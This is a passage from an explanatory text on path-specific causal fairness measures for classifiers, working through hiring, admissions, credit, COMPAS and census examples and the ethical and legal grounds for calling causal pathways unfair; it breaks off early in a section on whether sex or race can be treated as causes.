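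Ashurst and colleagues measure such differences with the path-specific introduced effect:

|effect on Ŷ along the chosen pathways| − |effect on Y along the corresponding pathways|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each effect counts, not its direction. A positive result means that the pathway has a larger effect on the predictions than on the labels.

In one example, reviewers score job applicants who have a degree in either mathematics or statistics. The reviewers value both degrees at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men hold 80% of the mathematics degrees, and women hold 80% of the statistics degrees. A developer trains a model to predict the reviewers' scores from the degree alone.

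The model with the smallest squared error predicts the average score for each degree. For mathematics this is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6, and for statistics it is 4.4. The model therefore penalises a statistics degree, although the reviewers did not. Changing an applicant from a man to a woman lowers the chance of a mathematics degree from 80% to 20%, which lowers the average prediction by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 points. The effect of sex through degree was zero in the labels, so the introduced effect is 0.72.

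| Effect of changing sex from male to female | Reviewers' scores | Model without sex | Model with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Through degree | 0 | −0.72 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | −0.72 | −2 |

Comparing overall gaps would miss this. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of work by English language learners, defines bias amplification as a larger gap between groups in the predictions than in the training data. By that definition, the model that omits sex reduces bias, because the gap falls from 2 points to 0.72. But the model still marks down everyone with a statistics degree, including the men.

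The last column shows the result of the developer adding sex as an input. Degree then provides no further information about the reviewers' scores, so the introduced effect disappears, but the model fully reproduces the reviewers' direct discrimination. A pathway can therefore be unfair even when the introduced effect along it is zero.

### When training introduces an effect

Ashurst and colleagues give a condition that developers can check on the graph before training. It applies to optimal classifiers, which perform as well as possible on the training objective with the available inputs. For these classifiers, an introduced effect can be unavoidable only if one of the chosen pathways reaches Ŷ through an input that may still provide information about the label once the other inputs are known. Degree meets this condition only if sex is not an input, in which case degree helps predict the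 reviewers' bias.

If no chosen pathway meets the condition, at least one optimal classifier has no introduced effect. If one does, an introduced effect is possible, depending on the actual equations. The result does not cover suboptimal classifiers, such as those trained on too little data.

An introduced effect can occur even when the labels are unbiased. Suppose the reviewers ignored sex but gave higher scores for coding experience, which the job requires and which more of the male applicants have. A model given only the degree could still penalise all statisticians, including those who code well, because statisticians would have less coding experience on average.

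In another example, a model uses students' results in an initial test to predict whether they will pass the final test of a music course. The labels do not differ between men and women, because equal numbers of each have high musical aptitude and the final test treats both sexes alike. However, all men with high aptitude pass the initial test, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. The best prediction is about 0.9 for students who passed the initial test and 0.1 for those who failed. Women's predictions are therefore 4 percentage points lower on average, entirely because of the initial test.

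Adding sex as an input closes this gap, because the model can adjust for the fact that the initial test underrates some women. The prediction rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the test and falls from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed. As in the red-car example, a direct effect offsets an indirect one. Ashurst and colleagues note that talented women who passed the initial test may still consider their lower prediction unfair.

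Ashurst and colleagues tested how often training widens the overall gap by generating random six-variable models whose graphs allowed it to widen. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of 1,000 models when the objective rewarded only correct yes-or-no answers, and in 16% of another 1,000 when it rewarded accurate probabilities, as squared error does. The problem therefore also occurs outside specially constructed examples, but these figures are weak evidence of how common it is in real data.

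Introduced effects also matter for pathways the analyst has accepted. Path-specific methods usually limit the effect along π and leave the other pathways unrestricted. Ashurst and colleagues warn that if a developer suppresses a direct effect during training, the model may reproduce part of it through an accepted input such as degree. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a stricter rule in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*: the effect on Ŷ along each accepted pathway must equal the effect on Y along the same pathway. The model that penalises statistics degrees would fail this test even if the analyst had accepted the pathway through degree. But the rule takes the labels as its standard, so if reviewers had undervalued statistics because many women study it, the model would have to undervalue it too.

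## How does the choice of pathways change the number?

The analyst decides which pathways count as unfair, and the same classifier can have a large unfair effect under one choice and none under another. In the hiring example for a physically demanding job, sex affects an applicant's score along three pathways: directly, through years of career break (D), and through physical strength (M). The employer hires anyone who scores 6 or more. The analyst can choose among eight sets of unfair pathways, from none to all three.

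The woman in the earlier example has two points for qualifications, a two-year career break and a strength of 3. Her score is 3, so the classifier rejects her. Changing her sex to male adds 1 point along the direct arrow, 2 through the career break and 2 through strength.

| Unfair pathways | Score after the change | Decision | Effect on score | Effect on decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Reject | 0 | 0 |
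| Direct | 4 | Reject | 1 | 0 |
| Career break | 5 | Reject | 2 | 0 |
| Strength | 5 | Reject | 2 | 0 |
| Direct and career break | 6 | Hire | 3 | 1 |
| Direct and strength | 6 | Hire | 3 | 1 |
| Career break and strength | 7 | Hire | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | Hire | 5 | 1 |

None of the three pathways affects the decision on its own, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would report an effect of zero for each. Any two together would have got her the job, and the total effect is 1.

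Chikahara and colleagues draw their hiring graph twice, with different unfair pathways. In their version, D is the number of children. In the first drawing, only the direct arrow is unfair, so this woman's unfair effect would be 0. In the second, the pathway through D is also unfair, so her unfair effect would be 1. The classifier and the applicant are the same in both cases, and only the judgement about D differs.

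How much the choice matters also depends on how close the applicant is to the threshold. A woman with four points for qualifications starts at 5, so changing any one pathway is enough to get her hired. A woman with no points for qualifications starts at 1 and reaches 6 only if all three pathways change.

### Why the effects do not add up

The effects on the score do add up: 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Each input has a fixed weight in the score, so the points that one pathway contributes do not depend on the others. Chiappa and Gillam work out the effect for a larger linear model, in which A affects the outcome Y directly and through a mediator M, and M affects Y both directly and through another mediator, L. If these are the unfair pathways, the effect of changing A from 0 to 1 is

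b_AY + b_AM·b_MY + b_AM·b_ML·b_LY,

where b_AM is the coefficient on the arrow from A to M, and so on. Each pathway contributes the product of the coefficients along it, and the effect of a set of pathways is the sum of these products. In the hiring example, being a man shortens the career break by two years and each year costs one point, so that pathway contributes (−2) × (−1) = 2.

A threshold breaks this rule because the decision depends only on which side of it the score falls, so whether one pathway changes the decision can depend on which others have changed. The separate effects can also add up to more than the total effect. If the employer hired everyone who scored at least 4, each pathway alone would be enough to change the decision, so the three separate effects would sum to 3 while the total effect would be 1.

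The number also depends on the scale of measurement. Nabi and Shpitser measured the effect of sex on income as an odds ratio. Chiappa and Gillam's approximate formula shows that the contributions of pathways multiply on that scale, so two pathways that each doubled a person's odds of a high income would together quadruple them.

Pearl proved a relationship between direct and indirect effects that holds even when they do not add up. For a change from the reference value a' to a,

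total effect (a' to a) = indirect effect (a' to a) − direct effect (a to a').

The last term measures the direct effect of the reverse change, from a back to a'. Both terms on the right involve the same mixed case, Y(a', M(a)), in which the mediators have changed but the direct arrow has not. The indirect effect compares this mixed case with the starting point, and the reversed direct effect compares it with the end point. Subtracting the reversed direct effect from the indirect effect therefore cancels the mixed case and leaves the difference between end and start. The equation also holds with "direct" and "indirect" swapped.

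For example, if the employer hired only at 8 or above, changing the direct arrow alone would leave the woman at 4, and changing both indirect pathways would bring her to 7. Both effects would therefore be 0, although the total effect would be 1. Starting from her score of 8 as a man, removing the direct point would lower her score to 7 and she would not be hired, an effect of −1. Pearl's equation then gives the total effect as 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, the reverse change has an equal and opposite effect, so subtracting that effect is the same as adding the forward one.

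Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, propose a way to make the pathways' contributions add up to the total change in the prediction. They switch the pathways one after another, record how much each switch changes the prediction, and average each pathway's changes over every possible order. This average is called a Shapley value. For the woman in the hiring example, with the threshold at 6, the second pathway to switch always gets her the job. Each pathway comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The direct arrow has the same value as the pathway through strength, although it adds half as many points. Changing any one pathway alone still has an effect of 0.

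Pan and colleagues compared this method with adding up the effects of single pathways on two standard datasets. Adult contains 48,842 people and is used to predict whether their income exceeds $50,000. COMPAS contains 6,172 defendants from Broward County and is used to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. Depending on the type of classifier, the sum of the single effects differed from the gap between the groups' predictions by 23% to 29% of the gap's size on Adult and 59% to 66% on COMPAS. The sum of the Shapley contributions differed from it by 7% to 10% on Adult and 6% to 15% on COMPAS. In theory the Shapley contributions should add up to the gap exactly, so estimation error probably explains part of the mismatch for both methods.

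### Starting from the other reference value

If the employer hires only at 7 or above, changing the woman's sex through the career break alone raises her score from 3 to 5, but the employer still rejects her, so the effect is 0. As a man, the same person would have no career break, a strength of 5 and a score of 8. If we give him the two-year break he would have had as a woman, and change nothing else, his score falls to 6 and the employer rejects him, so the effect is −1. Both calculations change only the career-break pathway, but their results differ because the other two pathways have their female values in the first and their male values in the second.

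Averages depend on the reference value too. Recall the employer who looks at whether applicants have a degree, and who hires 56% of men and 30% of women. Pearl's formulas give these effects, in percentage points:

| | Changing men to women | Changing women to men |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −24 | +20 |
| Indirect effect, through degrees | −6 | +2 |
| Total effect | −26 | +26 |

At this employer, a degree raises a man's chance of being hired by 60 percentage points and a woman's by only 20. The share of men with degrees is 10 points higher than the share of women. Under the hiring rates for men, this gap accounts for 6 points, which is how much men's chance of being hired would fall if they had women's qualifications. Under the hiring rates for women, it accounts for 2 points, which is how much women's chance would rise if they had men's qualifications.

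Software can average them instead of choosing one. *CausalFairnessInAction*, Mahajan's 2025 paper on a Python library for fairness audits, takes half the difference between the forward effect and the reverse effect. In the degree example, this gives a direct effect of (−24 − 20)/2 = −22 points and an indirect effect of (−6 − 2)/2 = −4 points. They add up to −26, as they always will when there is no confounding, because they are the average of Pearl's two equations. However, −4 is not the answer to either of the two questions about qualifications.

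### Pathways that cancel

If the employer deducted two points from men instead of giving them an extra one, the score would become −2A + Q − D + M. Changing the woman's sex along the direct arrow would then lower her score from 3 to 1, while changing it through the career break would still raise it from 3 to 5. Changing it along both pathways would leave her score at 3. An analyst who considered both pathways unfair would therefore find no unfair effect on her score, and so none on the decision at any threshold. An analyst who objected only to the direct arrow would find a 2-point penalty for men, and one who objected only to the career break would find a 2-point advantage for them.

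The employer may have intended this, as compensation for women's longer breaks. But the balance holds only while the difference in career breaks is two years. If it shrank to one, the same formula would leave men a point worse off along the two pathways combined. It therefore helps to report the effect of each pathway as well as the combined one. (Here the effects cancel within one person's score. In an average, effects on different people can cancel as well.)

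Some methods deliberately make pathways cancel. Chiappa and Gillam use a linear model to describe one by Kilbertus and colleagues, which removes the attribute's direct influence and sets b_MY = −b_ML·b_LY, so that the mediator M's direct influence on Y exactly offsets its influence through L. Chiappa and Gillam object that the prediction then loses everything M could have contributed, including information unrelated to the attribute.

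Pan and colleagues found pathways with opposite effects in a health and nutrition survey of 14,704 people. They trained a model to predict whether people would survive for 15 years, then split the gap between its predictions for white and non-white people into contributions from each pathway. The pathway through blood protein contributed 0.0077 to the gap in favour of white people, while the one through blood cell counts contributed −0.0082. These sum to −0.0005, so an analyst who looked only at the combined figure would see almost no effect. The largest contribution, 0.0324, came through poverty and eligibility for food programmes.

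### How the detail of the graph limits the choice

An arrow stands for every mechanism between two variables that the graph does not show separately. In the hiring example, the arrow from sex to career break covers all the reasons women take longer breaks. Perhaps women spend one of their two extra years on childcare and the other looking for work because other employers turned them away. An analyst might accept the first reason and object to the second, but with this graph they can only classify the whole pathway through D as fair or unfair.

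If the analyst adds childcare and job search to the graph as separate variables, the pathway through the career break splits in two. Changing the woman's sex along the direct arrow and through job search alone raises her score from 3 to 5, and the employer still rejects her. In the coarser graph, changing it along the direct arrow and through the whole career break raised her score to 6, which was enough for the employer to accept her. The more detailed graph therefore reduces the unfair effect on the decision from 1 to 0, even though the classifier is the same. Each additional pathway also doubles the number of sets of pathways the analyst could choose.

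Which effects count as "direct" also depends on the graph. Pearl describes a firm that wants to know what would happen if a competitor believed the firm had made a certain decision, while the firm secretly told some of its own agents to ignore that decision. If the graph leaves out these agents, any effect the decision has through them becomes part of the direct arrow from the decision to the result.

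Sometimes the data force the analyst to use a coarse graph. When Pan and colleagues cannot put neighbouring variables in a consistent causal order, they merge them into one. In the nutrition survey, they treat a person's poverty index and eligibility for food programmes as a single variable, so nobody can use their results to object to influence through one and accept influence through the other.

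Grouping effects by input also loses detail. Race affected the survival predictions through the sedimentation rate, the speed at which red blood cells settle in a test tube. The direct pathway from race to the sedimentation rate contributed 0.0060 of this effect, and the pathway that runs through poverty first contributed 0.0031. An analyst who could only accept or reject the sedimentation rate as an input would have to treat both pathways alike.

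### Choices in census and credit data

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, ask the analyst to choose variables instead of pathways. The analyst lists "redlining attributes", which a decision-maker has no objective justification for using. In their loan example, postcode is a redlining attribute and income is not. Every pathway that passes through a redlining attribute counts as indirect discrimination, the direct arrow counts as direct discrimination, and the effect along the remaining pathways counts as explainable.

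They applied this to the Adult data and to 60,421 records from the 2001 Dutch census. Sex was the sensitive attribute, and marital status was the only redlining attribute. The table shows, in percentage points, how changing women to men affects the recorded outcomes.

| Dataset and outcome | Direct effect | Effect through marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Dutch census, occupation | 22.0 | 0.1 |

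Zhang and colleagues count an effect as discrimination if it exceeds 5 points, a threshold they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. By this standard, the Adult data contain only indirect discrimination and the Dutch data only direct discrimination. The result for Adult depends entirely on treating marital status as an unfair pathway. If it were considered fair, only the direct effect of 2.5 points would remain, which is below the threshold. The same change would make almost no difference to the Dutch result.

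These figures also depend on a graph that Zhang and colleagues learned from the data with an algorithm. To keep the computation manageable, they first reduced every variable in the Adult dataset to two values. Marital status, for example, has only two categories.

The test can miss discrimination because it counts only positive effects, and an effect can change with the reference value. To detect discrimination against either sex, it looks for an effect above 5 points both when women become men and when men become women. Suppose everyone in a population is like the woman in the hiring example, the employer hires at 7, and career break is the redlining attribute. The effect through career breaks is then 0 for women who become men and −100 points for men who become women. Neither is above 5, so the test finds no indirect discrimination, even though every man would lose the job if he had taken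 a woman's career break.

Chiappa and Gillam choose similar pathways for Adult, using Nabi and Shpitser's graph. They treat the direct arrow from sex to income as unfair, along with every pathway that goes from sex to marital status and on to income. There are four such pathways, since marital status can affect income directly, through education, through work (type of employer, occupation and hours), or through education and then work. They treat any influence of sex on education or work that bypasses marital status as fair. So a difference in working hours between men and women is unfair only to the extent that it arises through marital status.

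The German Credit data classify 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. Chiappa and Gillam object to the direct influence of sex and to its influence through the applicant's current account, savings and housing, but they accept its influence through the amount and duration of the loan. Their graph combines current account, savings and housing into one variable, so an analyst who uses it cannot object to the influence through housing while accepting the influence through savings.

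Chikahara and colleagues later reused both graphs with the same unfair pathways. This makes the two methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show how either would perform with a different choice of unfair pathways.

Mahajan's audit of the Adult dataset found almost the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result. Mahajan trained a logistic regression that was 20.3 percentage points less likely to predict a high income for women than for men. The direct effect accounted for 16.5 points, and the effect through education and occupation for 3.9.

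The two analyses do not necessarily contradict each other. Mahajan measures effects on predictions, Zhang and colleagues measure effects on labels, and they use different graphs. Mahajan's mediators do not include marital status, so any influence of sex through marital status counts as direct. Mahajan interprets the 16.5 points as the effect of simply having the social identity of a woman. That interpretation is too strong if much of the effect comes from differences in marital status. The studies also prepare the data differently, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the missing mediator.

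The effects also depend on which groups are compared. When Mahajan compared Black women with white men, the gap in predictions rose from 20.3 to 22.1 points. The direct effect fell to 15.2 points, while the effect through education and occupation rose to 6.9.

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the graph more directly by analysing the same data with two different graphs. They studied the effect of sex on death among 299 patients with heart failure. One graph came from a medical expert and the research literature, and the other from an algorithm that infers causal links from data. The algorithm found only 7 of the 27 links in the expert's graph.

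| Effect of sex on death | Expert's graph | Algorithm's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Indirect | −4.5 points | +5.0 points |

Both effects changed sign, but this is weak evidence that the true answer depends on the graph. The sample was small, and the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 points. The expert's graph also contained loops, which the definition of a path-specific effect does not allow.

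The change in the available pathways is clearer. In the algorithm's graph, the only remaining mediator was ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. All the other mediators, such as smoking, became confounders. An analyst who objected to the pathway from sex through smoking could therefore measure its effect with the expert's graph but not with the algorithm's, which has no such pathway.

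## On what grounds is a pathway called unfair?

The formulas for a path-specific effect apply to any set of pathways π. An analyst could class the direct arrow from race to a loan decision as fair and the pathway through income as unfair, and still get a number. The judgement about which pathways are unfair has to come from outside the model. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, say that this judgement takes ethical and sociological thought, and that a dataset alone may not settle it. Researchers have based such judgements on relevance to the job, people's responsibility for their choices, legal doctrine, and the decision of an accountable institution.

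### Relevance and responsibility

Nabi and Shpitser accept a fitness test in hiring for construction but not for accounting, on the ground that fitness is relevant only to the construction job. They call the choice of unfair pathways a "domain specific issue" and give no general rule for making it. They treat human intuition as the gold standard for definitions of fairness, so they reject any definition that gives counter-intuitive results in examples.

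Relevance is a matter of degree. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because their graduates have done best in the job. This preference disproportionately excludes African-American applicants. University rank may well help predict performance, but if that were enough to justify the preference, an employer could justify almost any proxy that improved accuracy. Chockler and Halpern think the government would need a strong business case for it.

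Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, appeal to responsibility. They draw on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of things they cannot control. They also cite studies in which most participants favoured redistribution, but the amount depended on how much control people had over their outcomes. On this view, a pathway is unfair if the attribute affects the prediction through circumstances the person did not choose.

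These two grounds can conflict. In the earlier example of hiring for a physically demanding job, sex affects an applicant's score directly, and also through career breaks and strength. Someone who goes by relevance will accept the pathway through strength, and will object to the one through career breaks if a break does not make people worse at the job. Someone who goes by responsibility may do the opposite, since some people choose their career breaks but nobody chooses how their sex affects their strength.

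### Resolving and proxy variables

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues label variables instead of pathways. They concede that judging every pathway would be more comprehensive, but call it "tedious in practice".

A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy variable is one that the attribute influences and that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. A prediction exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a directed path from the attribute to the prediction passes through a proxy.

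The two labels come with opposite defaults for unlabelled variables, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic and the benevolent viewpoints. Suppose an employer adds applicants' hobbies to the inputs, and sex influences hobbies. The skeptic treats the influence of hobbies as unfair until someone justifies it, and the benevolent analyst treats it as fair until someone objects. The skeptic therefore has to defend every variable they accept, while the benevolent analyst has to identify every proxy and will accept any they overlook.

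Taken literally, the benevolent rule would also accept a direct arrow from the attribute to the prediction, because it passes through no proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing the attribute itself from the traces of it that a classifier receives, such as a name or a photograph, which they count as potential proxies. An analyst could likewise label the entry for sex on an application form as a proxy.

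A label on a variable also covers every pathway that leads to it. If strength is labelled a resolving variable, the analyst accepts every pathway through it, including any part of the effect that arises because schools gave girls fewer chances to play sport. Adding school sport to the graph would not change this, because the longer pathway still passes through strength. To object to that part, the analyst has to label individual pathways rather than variables.

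To test for proxy discrimination, Kilbertus and colleagues change the proxy instead of the attribute. A predictor passes if

Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p'))

for all values p and p' of the proxy P, where do(P = p) is an intervention that sets P to p. For example, let P be a numerical rating of an applicant's postcode, and suppose that race and postcode both affect income: X = αA + βP + N, where N is noise. A bank that predicts repayment from X − βP passes the test, because the postcode's influence on income cancels out and leaves αA + N. Race still affects the prediction through α, which the benevolent viewpoint accepts. The test covers all of the postcode's influence, whereas a path-specific effect through postcode includes only influence that starts with race.

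*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) defines proxies more strictly, as variables so closely correlated with the attribute that using them has almost the same impact as using the attribute itself. Chockler and Halpern point out that a proxy need not be an effect of the attribute. For example, parents' religion is a good proxy for an applicant's religion, but it is a cause of the applicant's religion, so no directed path from the applicant's religion passes through it. Chockler and Halpern therefore treat every ancestor of a sensitive variable as sensitive too.

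### Counterfactual fairness

The criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, counterfactual fairness, leaves no pathways to label. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a' of the attribute, where X stands for the person's other recorded features. In words, a person with these features would have had the same chance of each prediction if their attribute had been different. This is the limiting case in which π contains every pathway. Kusner and colleagues also give a path-dependent version that exempts chosen variables by holding them at their recorded values. If no variable is exempt, it reduces to the original.

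Under the original criterion, all influence of the attribute is unfair, including the influence that sex has, through strength, on hiring for physical work. Unless effects happen to cancel, the classifier can use only inputs that the attribute does not affect, or estimates of the noise terms.

When effects do cancel, the criterion can miss discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a company that sets salaries by these equations, with A = 1 for men:

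W = −A + U_W

Y = A + W + U_Y

W is performance and Y is salary. Women perform one unit better than they would have as men, and an executive's subconscious bias adds one unit to men's salaries. Each employee's salary would therefore be the same if their sex had been different, so the salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness. Yet women earn one unit less than men who perform equally well. An analyst who put only the direct arrow from sex to salary in π would find the bias.

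### Which statistical tests make sense

Whether pathways are judged fair or unfair also affects the choice among fairness tests that do not use a causal model. Chiappa and Isaac argue that if every pathway from the attribute to the label is unfair, the appropriate test is demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group. If every pathway is fair, predictions may differ between groups as long as they are equally accurate for each. Analysts can test this by comparing error rates or by checking calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the predicted outcome equally often in each group.

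They apply this to the dispute over COMPAS, the risk assessment tool used in Broward County. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The tool's developer, Equivant, replied that the scores were calibrated. Later analyses confirmed this and showed that the tool could not also have had equal error rates, because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

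Chiappa and Isaac consider both tests inappropriate here. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, often those with many non-white residents, so race affects who gets arrested as well as who offends. A tool that predicted arrest records perfectly would pass both tests and reproduce the full effect of that policing. Their objection depends on treating the pathway through policing as unfair, but few people would defend rating someone as more dangerous because more police patrol their street.

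### Is department choice a fair pathway?

At Berkeley in 1973, most of the gap between men's and women's admission rates arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues use department choice as their example of a resolving variable. Kusner and colleagues also accept it, on grounds of responsibility. They consider the higher rejection rate for women acceptable if applicants control which course they apply for, and write that free will "overrides" any cultural conditions behind the difference.

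A year later, in the paper by Loftus and colleagues, the same four researchers were less willing to accept this. They quote Bickel and colleagues, who analysed the Berkeley figures in 1975 and concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that were generally more crowded and less well funded, and that often led to poorer jobs. Applicants had some say in where they applied, but not in the gender norms they grew up with or the number of female professors they could look up to. If responsibility is what makes a pathway fair, a pathway through a choice made under such pressure is at most partly fair.

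A defender of the university can reply that it did not create those pressures. Chiappa and Isaac distinguish the university's responsibility from society's. If discouragement kept women out of some departments, the pathway through department choice could be unfair on society's part but still fair on the university's. This reply seems better than the appeal to free will because it does not assume that the choices were free. But it addresses only whether the university discriminated, and gives no reason to think the outcome was fair to the women.

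The reply also fails if the university itself made the departments that women chose harder to enter. Chiappa and Isaac say that if a college lowered admission rates in those departments because women chose them, the arrow from department to admission would be unfair. A university could also make these departments harder to enter by giving them less money because many women studied there, since they would then have fewer places to offer. An investigator could not tell from admission figures whether either happened, because the figures show how selective each department was but not why. The investigator would need budgets and records of how the university allocated places.

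Someone who considers the pathway unfair may still want an admissions classifier to take department into account, because each department has a limited number of places and ignoring this would not create more. Loftus and colleagues say that fairness requires addressing the root causes of the different choices of department, which lie largely outside the classifier.

Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, bring some of these wider causes into the model by treating social conditions as sensitive attributes. They cite evidence that patients from poor neighbourhoods are more likely to return to hospital after sepsis than patients from richer ones with the same individual risk factors. A classifier could therefore be fair with respect to race and still disadvantage people from poor neighbourhoods. Under their definition, a decision is fair if the person would have received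 the same one had their sensitive attributes, both individual and social, been the advantaged ones. For Berkeley, this might mean adding applicants' schooling and the encouragement they received, although the university's records would probably not contain this information.

### How the pathways correspond to discrimination law

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim associate the direct effect with disparate treatment and indirect effects with disparate impact, two doctrines in American law. Disparate impact concerns neutral rules that harm one group more than another. An employer can defend such a rule by showing business necessity, meaning that the rule is relevant enough to the business to justify the harm. Plečko and Bareinboim represent business necessity as a list that assigns each pathway a one if it may transmit an effect, or a zero if its effect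 on the prediction must be zero.

Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this by imagining a court ruling on COMPAS. The court allows differences in age and sex to explain part of the racial gap in risk predictions, but not a direct effect of race or an effect through offence records. The company's predictions then violate both doctrines, because the direct effect accounts for 6 percentage points of the gap and the effect through offence records for 7.7. If the court had instead accepted offence records as a business necessity, an effect through them would have been lawful as long as it matched the corresponding effect on actual reoffending. Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice of what to allow "arbitrary".

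In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim also distinguish weak business necessity from strong. Both require the effect on the score to equal the effect on the label, but only strong necessity allows the decision threshold to make the effect on the decision larger. In the earlier example of a company hiring people with PhDs, the effect of sex through PhDs was 10 points on the score and 20 points on the decision. If the effect on the labels were also 10 points, weak necessity would permit the score but not the decisions, and strong necessity would permit both.

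The match between pathways and doctrines is loose in several ways:

- Disparate impact is not limited to indirect effects. Plečko and Bareinboim themselves say in *Mind the Gap* that it may cover direct effects, indirect effects and differences due to confounding. A path-specific effect leaves out the last of these, because confounding does not travel along a directed path from the attribute.
- Disparate treatment can run through a mediator. If an employer rejects everyone from a certain postcode in order to exclude a racial group, it is treating people differently because of their race, although the graph shows an indirect pathway.
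- The cause at issue may be different. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 Supreme Court case on housing, *Inclusive Communities*, under which a plaintiff must show a strong causal connection between the defendant's practice and the disparity. A path-specific effect measures what the attribute causes, not what the practice causes.

A court could therefore find discrimination where the measured unfair effect is zero, or find none where the effect is large. The measure can serve only as evidence in a legal argument.

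Enforcement also changes with politics. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, makes employers liable for practices with a disparate impact unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. The order did not repeal Title VII, and individuals can still sue under it. The European Union's nearest equivalent is indirect discrimination. The EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work covers neutral rules that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Under that test, an employer must show more than a mediator's relevance to the job to justify the pathway through it, because a less harmful way of selecting people might have worked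 as well.

### Recording and contesting the choice

If no formula can settle which pathways are unfair, someone has to decide and answer for the decision. Chockler and Halpern give this role to a regulator. A bank seeking certification for its lending software would ask the regulator to treat certain variables, such as salary, as "allowed". The bank would have to support its request with data, perhaps by showing that without salary its decisions would be so poor that it would stop lending. The software is then fair if changing the sensitive variables, while holding the allowed ones fixed, does not change the outcome for any applicant. Groups that still consider the software discriminatory could challenge the regulator's list in court.

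Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, want institutions to commit to which causal pathways are allowed before they deploy a classifier. Otherwise, a bank accused of discriminating by sex could search its data afterwards for a harmless explanation, such as education or postcode. Under their proposal, the bank publishes a numbered version of its causal graph, with each pathway marked as allowed or disallowed. Each decision then comes with a digitally signed record of the inputs, the prediction, each pathway's contribution and a code identifying the graph's version. The bank links these records cryptographically so that an auditor can detect later changes.

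The main measure in these audits is the causal harm rate, the share of people whose decision would change if their attribute changed only along the disallowed pathways. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested it on 10,000 simulated loan applicants matched to summary statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The table shows results for three versions of the simulation.

| How sex affects the decision | Men approved | Women approved | Causal harm rate |
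|---|---|---|---|
| Only through debt and credit score (allowed) | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Also directly (disallowed) | 45.0% | 16.3% | 43.0% |
| Also directly, but the published graph omits the direct arrow | 45.0% | 16.3% | 1.2% |

The harm rate is zero in the first row because Kareem and Çeliktaş declared the pathways through debt and credit score allowed. Someone who thinks that women's credit scores reflect earlier discrimination would call the same gap in approvals unfair. In the last row, the classifier discriminates just as much as in the second, but the harm rate falls below the 5% limit that Kareem and Çeliktaş set for compliance. The signatures would show that the bank had not altered its graph, but a bank could comply by publishing an incomplete graph from the start.

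Two experts drew the graph independently, then resolved their differences using supervisory guidance and Plečko and Bareinboim's work. Kareem and Çeliktaş measured how far the experts had agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.81 on which arrows to include and 0.74 on which to allow. Both scores are fairly high, but we can't infer much from two experts on one lending problem about how often people would agree on something as contested as department choice.

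*Causal Humility* (2026) proposes a document called a Causal Card to make such disagreements visible. It builds on model cards and datasheets, which developers already use to describe a model's intended uses and the origins of its data. A Causal Card gives the reasoning behind one fairness claim, including choices that someone could reasonably dispute, such as omitting a mechanism or how a pathway is classified. It also records whether the finding holds under other plausible choices. For the classifier in the simplified Berkeley example, which uses only the applicant's department, the card would show no unfair effect of sex on predictions if department choice is a fair pathway, and an unfair effect of 14 percentage points if it is not.

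## Can sex or race be treated as a cause?

A path-specific effect depends on a supposition such as "if this applicant had been a man". The analyst models this by replacing a 0 with a 1 in some of the equations. Critics doubt that the replacement corresponds to anything in the world.

Some parts of the calculation are more open to this doubt than others. Changing the sex recorded on the form is straightforward for the woman who applied for the physically demanding job. But her unfair effect also depended on the career break she would have taken as a man, and therefore on how her life would have gone.

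### "No causation without manipulation"

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined this slogan. Applied to race and sex, the argument has four steps:

1. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between what happens to them with it and what would happen without it.
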